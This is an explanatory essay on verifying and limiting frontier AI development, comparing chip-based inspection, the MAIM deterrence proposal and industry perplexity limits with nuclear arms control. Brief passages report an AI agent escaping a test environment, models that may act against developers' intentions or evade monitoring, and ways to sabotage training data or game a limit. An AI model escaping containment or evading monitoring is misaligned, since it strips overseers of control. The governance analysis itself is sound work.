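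Baker considers one kind of AI rule, on training that uses very large numbers of specialized chips, and one way to check it, through mechanisms built onto the chips. He argues that with enough preparation, the obstacles to checking would be no worse than those governments overcame in the nuclear case. For example, companies may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear bases. By his rough calculations, the direct cost of inspections would be no higher than what states already accept for nuclear ones. The preparation is needed because engineers first have to develop chip checks that don't expose a company's data and software.

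Hendrycks and colleagues describe possible checks on chips. A chip could time signals from several known points to work out its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, enough to tell whether it is in the right country. It could also need regular permission to keep running, or be blocked from connecting to chips that are not on an approved list. Cameras that reveal tampering could confirm that declared chips stay where they are. Smugglers might defeat any one of these checks, which is why *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification.

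Inspectors would still have to know what to look for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that a rule should ideally ban dangerous development directly, but that nobody understands the dangers well enough to write such a rule. The paper therefore uses the size of a training run as a substitute. Inspectors would first rule out computers too weak for a large run, such as home PCs, and then check how operators use the rest.

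The amount of computation used in training now looks like a poor proxy for how dangerous a model is. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set its reporting threshold at that number, so the same rule today would miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Baker foresaw the problem and suggested updating the threshold as training methods improve. But lowering it would cover more companies and more harmless models, which would raise the cost of inspections.

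*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the more basic objection that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements any trained expert can confirm, while no comparable test can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Researchers are studying the inner workings of models, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. An inspector can count the chips in a building and measure the power they draw without learning whether the model being trained on them is dangerous.

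METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, carried out something close to an inspection in autumn 2026, when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Nuclear inspectors also keep secrets, but NPT members have a legal duty to admit them, whereas Anthropic agreed to the assessment voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several organizations, with about as much access as the company's own risk teams.

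### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when they wrote their paper. They doubt that governments would keep a voluntary agreement to stop, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid. They propose that the major powers deter one another instead.

Suppose one country races to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. It could lose control of the system, or keep control and use it to dominate its rivals. Either outcome would endanger the rivals, so they have a reason to disable the project before it is finished. A government that expects this has little to gain from racing. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

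They set out a ladder of possible attacks, starting with spying and then secret sabotage, such as tampering with training data so that the finished model performs poorly. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants come next, followed by physical strikes on data centres and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

MAIM is closer to Israel's raid on Osirak than to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff its name recalls, because the attack comes before the dangerous technology exists. In that standoff, each side could destroy the other even after being attacked first. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, the claim is that no country is *able* to finish a superintelligence, since its rivals would lose less by attacking than by living with the result.

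One weakness of MAIM is that a rival has to know when to attack, and progress towards superintelligence is harder to recognise than a missile launch. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. A foreign intelligence agency would usually know less, so it might sabotage an ordinary commercial model or wait until the dangerous one was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the threat of sabotage gives countries a reason to accept inspection, perhaps by AI systems that examine a rival's code and report only whether it complies. They admit that such inspections are speculative. They also reject a moratorium partly because nobody could verify it, but poor verification would undermine MAIM too.

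The effects of sabotage might not last, either. A developer that keeps a spare copy of its model can resume training in another data centre, just as Iran replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet broke. Physical damage would be harder to recover from, because there are few very large sites and chips are scarce. Hendrycks and colleagues say that burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. That is a good reason not to build bunkers, but a country could instead spread its chips across many ordinary buildings.

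The larger problem is that the United States and China have nuclear weapons, so a missile aimed at a data centre in either country could start a nuclear war. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no such weapons when other countries bombed their nuclear facilities. Moving data centres away from cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, would save lives but would not remove that danger. Threats at the top of their escalation ladder are therefore hard to believe. Spying and secret sabotage are much more credible, but they would probably slow a rival rather than stop it.

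### Can developers agree on a limit themselves?

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that AI companies restrain themselves. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits for the industry (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safety methods improve. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

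Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers first calculate the model's loss. They take the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, take the natural logarithm, reverse its sign and average the results. Then

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gave the right word a probability of one-half in one place and one-eighth in another, its loss would be about 1.39 and its perplexity 4 (lower is better for both). A perplexity of 4 means the model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

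Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit. Developers measure loss after pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of text, so the measurement leaves out whatever the model gains from later reinforcement learning. The figures below, which Faisal reports from Kaplan's post, compare OpenAI models on loss and on Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

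| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan also argued that companies could easily cheat by making a model's loss look worse without weakening the model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

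Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) had made some of the same criticisms two days earlier in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Their extreme example of cheating is a model that gives every word containing the letter Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch a trick this crude but might struggle with subtler ones.

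Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies could keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. A company that later broke the agreement could catch up very quickly. This resembles nuclear latency and may have the same advantage, since companies may find a limit easier to accept if they know they could resume. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit, provided a reasonable third party enforces it. Their case is good, because a flawed measure can be improved once companies have accepted being measured.

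Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would instead restrict the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. This requires deciding which work counts, and they prefer a definition that wrongly includes some harmless work to one that lets dangerous work through. Sweden's defence research institute illustrates the risk of letting such work through, because it sometimes strayed beyond the protective research it was allowed to do.

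Both companies have already accepted short delays. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, and Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks in November. Each company could resume when it liked. A long pause would be harder to sustain while the best Chinese open models are only a few months behind, unless Chinese developers joined it or depend so heavily on copying American models that they would slow down too.

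Powerful governments enforce the norm against nuclear weapons, but they don't yet enforce promises among competing AI companies. OpenAI argues that cautious companies need shared rules so that they don't fall behind. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), it wrote that people around the world should democratically decide the limits on AI, but admitted that it didn't know how to arrange this.

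### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

Private companies build most advanced AI, whereas governments have been central to nuclear technology from the start. Acton points out that states or state-owned companies run many nuclear plants and that private operators need a licence. A treaty on AI would bind governments, which would then have to control companies that often know far more about the technology than governments do.

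Baker replies that nuclear inspections already restrict companies as well as governments. The ban on chemical weapons is perhaps a better precedent, because its international inspectors visit private chemical plants. Acton's own example also suggests that government involvement guarantees less than it seems to. In 2012 American regulators licensed a laser enrichment plant planned by GE Hitachi without considering whether the technology might help other countries get the bomb. The only assessment of that risk by anyone who knew the process in detail was the company's own, which was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

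Commercial value is a more serious objection. A country can do without nuclear power by burning gas or building dams, but there may be no good substitute for AI that does a large share of its office work. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that AI will be essential to national power, but argue that comparing it to electricity or the printing press leaves out its potential for mass destruction, which it shares with nuclear, chemical and biological technology. That potential is a fair reason to restrict particular abilities, such as help with making a virus, but a weaker reason to expect countries to give up the most capable general models, as the draft treaty asks.

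Governments also disagree about what they are trying to prevent. After Hiroshima, nobody doubted what a nuclear weapon could do. Before the first test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and calculations put the real risk lower. Nobody can calculate the risk of losing control of an AI system in this way, and experts' guesses range from near zero to more than 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this problem by arguing that countries don't need to agree about accidents to fear a rival with far better AI, though that fear can also persuade a country to race.

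Baker expects governments to accept more intrusive checks if the dangers come to seem more urgent. The discovery that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from inspectors was enough to strengthen the IAEA's inspections, without a nuclear war. He therefore recommends starting with a limited system that governments could tighten quickly after a similar shock, since the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. Those improvements took decades, and AI developers may move too fast to allow nearly as much time.
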